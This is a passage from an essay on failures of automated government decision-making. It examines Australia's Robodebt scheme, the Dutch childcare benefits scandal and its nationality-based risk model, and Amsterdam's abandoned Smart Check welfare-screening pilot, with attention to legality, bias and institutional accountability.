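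Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in late 2014 that using averages in this way did not fit the legislation. The proposal sent to the Cabinet a few months later did not mention the problem. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefits appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal against them, so no higher court had the chance to rule on the scheme for everybody. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that the scheme was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

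The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was invalid, after its solicitor-general had reached the same conclusion. In a later class action, the court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

The royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told it about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debts, and Holmes was confident that these were not the only such deaths. She found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to the Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed his colleagues to be misled, which he denies. She also found that officials had misled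 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government bodies, when he looked into the scheme in 2017. Ministers and officials then cited his report to defend the scheme.

The government repaid the money and settled the class action for A$112 million, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred some people for possible civil or criminal proceedings. In 2024 the public service's own investigation found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times between them. Only those who still worked there could be given penalties such as fines and demotions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, but reversed that decision in 2025.

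Public assurances explain little of the deference here. Recipients had reason to fear the department, which could take their tax refunds and send debt collectors after them. One minister had warned on television that people might end up in prison. Many paid even though they did not believe they owed anything. The assurances that mattered were those officials gave to the Cabinet and the Ombudsman, who were in a position to stop the scheme. Officials had a strong motive to give them, because the budget relied on the scheme to save well over A$1 billion.

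Robodebt is also evidence against the view that opacity is the main danger of automated decisions. Its method was simple division, and critics publicly explained the fault in early 2017, yet the scheme ran for almost three more years. If a government can ignore a well-known error in such a simple calculation, a tool that explains a neural network's decisions is unlikely to protect claimants unless someone has to act on what it reveals.

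### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays working parents a large share of their childcare costs in advance, and parents pay the rest. For years the tax administration held that a parent who could not prove she had paid her whole share was entitled to nothing. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,000, and a mother could show that she had paid €1,500 of her €2,000. A proportionate rule would have reduced her benefit by about €417. The tax administration would have demanded all €10,000 back. Over several years, such demands could add up to tens of thousands of euros, and the administration refused normal payment plans to parents whom it had labelled as deliberately or grossly at fault.

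From 2013 to 2019, the tax administration used machine learning at an earlier step. Its risk classification model learned from past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. It scored new applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report on the scandal, *Xenophobic Machines*, these staff were given no explanation of why a score was high. One of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

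The model was only partly to blame for the ruin of these families, and nobody has established how many parents it harmed. Many of the worst-treated parents came under suspicion because investigators suspected their childminding agency of fraud and then stopped the benefits of everyone who used it. Even when the model had selected a parent, she lost her money because of the all-or-nothing rule, which officials applied and judges upheld. Under a proportionate rule, a biased model would still have selected the wrong people for checks, which would have been a serious injustice, but far fewer of them would have gone bankrupt.

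The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in August 2017. A few months earlier, Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer in the tax administration, had written in a memo that the administration had acted wrongly in the same case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and Parliament learned of the memo only in 2020. When parents asked for their files in 2019, officials gave them pages that were almost completely blacked out. The lawyer Eva González Pérez, two members of Parliament, and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL were largely responsible for exposing the affair.

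In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee criticised ministers, officials, Parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after the next election. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, though the money stayed within the state. Prosecutors decided against a criminal case. By 2025 the state had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims, and it offered each at least €30,000.

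Slogans of trust had little to do with this. The tax administration hardly mentioned its risk model in public, and most parents did not know it existed, so assurances about it could not have persuaded them. The officials who checked high-scoring applications deferred to the score partly because they had nothing else to go on. Parents submitted to the demands because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Parliament had also pushed for severity, demanding a crackdown in 2013 after a much-publicised fraud by gangs using Bulgarian addresses and identities. Judges have since admitted that they kept to the harsh reading of the law for too long. Their court is probably the best example in these cases of an institution that people had good general reasons to trust but that was wrong on the point that mattered.

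### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department knew this history when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which new welfare applications needed further investigation. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025 with the city's cooperation. The city hoped the model would lead to fewer investigations of honest applicants, find more of the applications that had problems, and treat groups more equally than caseworkers did.

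The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so that a caseworker could see what raised a score. They included 15 factors, such as an applicant's earlier benefits and assets, and left out nationality, gender and age. They trained the model on data from about 3,400 earlier investigations.

Leaving out nationality did not make the model neutral, because other factors can partly stand in for it. The developers measured bias by how often the model flagged people whose applications turned out to be in order. In the first tests, it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others, until the difference had nearly disappeared.

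The city tested the model further instead of declaring it fair. In 2023 it ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months and compared the results with those of caseworkers working without the model. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often than others. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped, and it was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project in November 2023, after the city had spent roughly half a million euros on it.

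The pilot was small for the questions the city wanted to answer. Only a fraction of the 1,600 applicants were flagged, and only some of those flags were wrong, so the comparison between men and women rests on few people and might have come out differently in another three months. But a city that can't tell which group its model treats worse has no grounds to promise equal treatment, and the model offered no gain in accuracy to justify the risk.

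Some critics had opposed Smart Check regardless of the pilot's results. The city's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, objected to treating applicants as suspects at all. A pilot can't settle that objection, because it measures how well a model selects people for investigation, not whether the city should look for more people to investigate. Ending the project also doesn't show that the old method was fair. Caseworkers went back to choosing applications themselves, and the model had learned its first bias from data on their earlier choices.

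Law and hierarchy also shaped this outcome. The alderman had the power to stop the project and, after the childcare scandal, a strong political reason to avoid another one. He also had far less to lose than the Post Office did in 2013. Smart Check had not sent anyone to prison, no national budget depended on its savings, and the city could admit failure without owing compensation. The Post Office had won hundreds of convictions with Horizon's figures, and admitting that those figures might be wrong would have reopened every case. Its managers therefore had a reason to keep calling the system robust.
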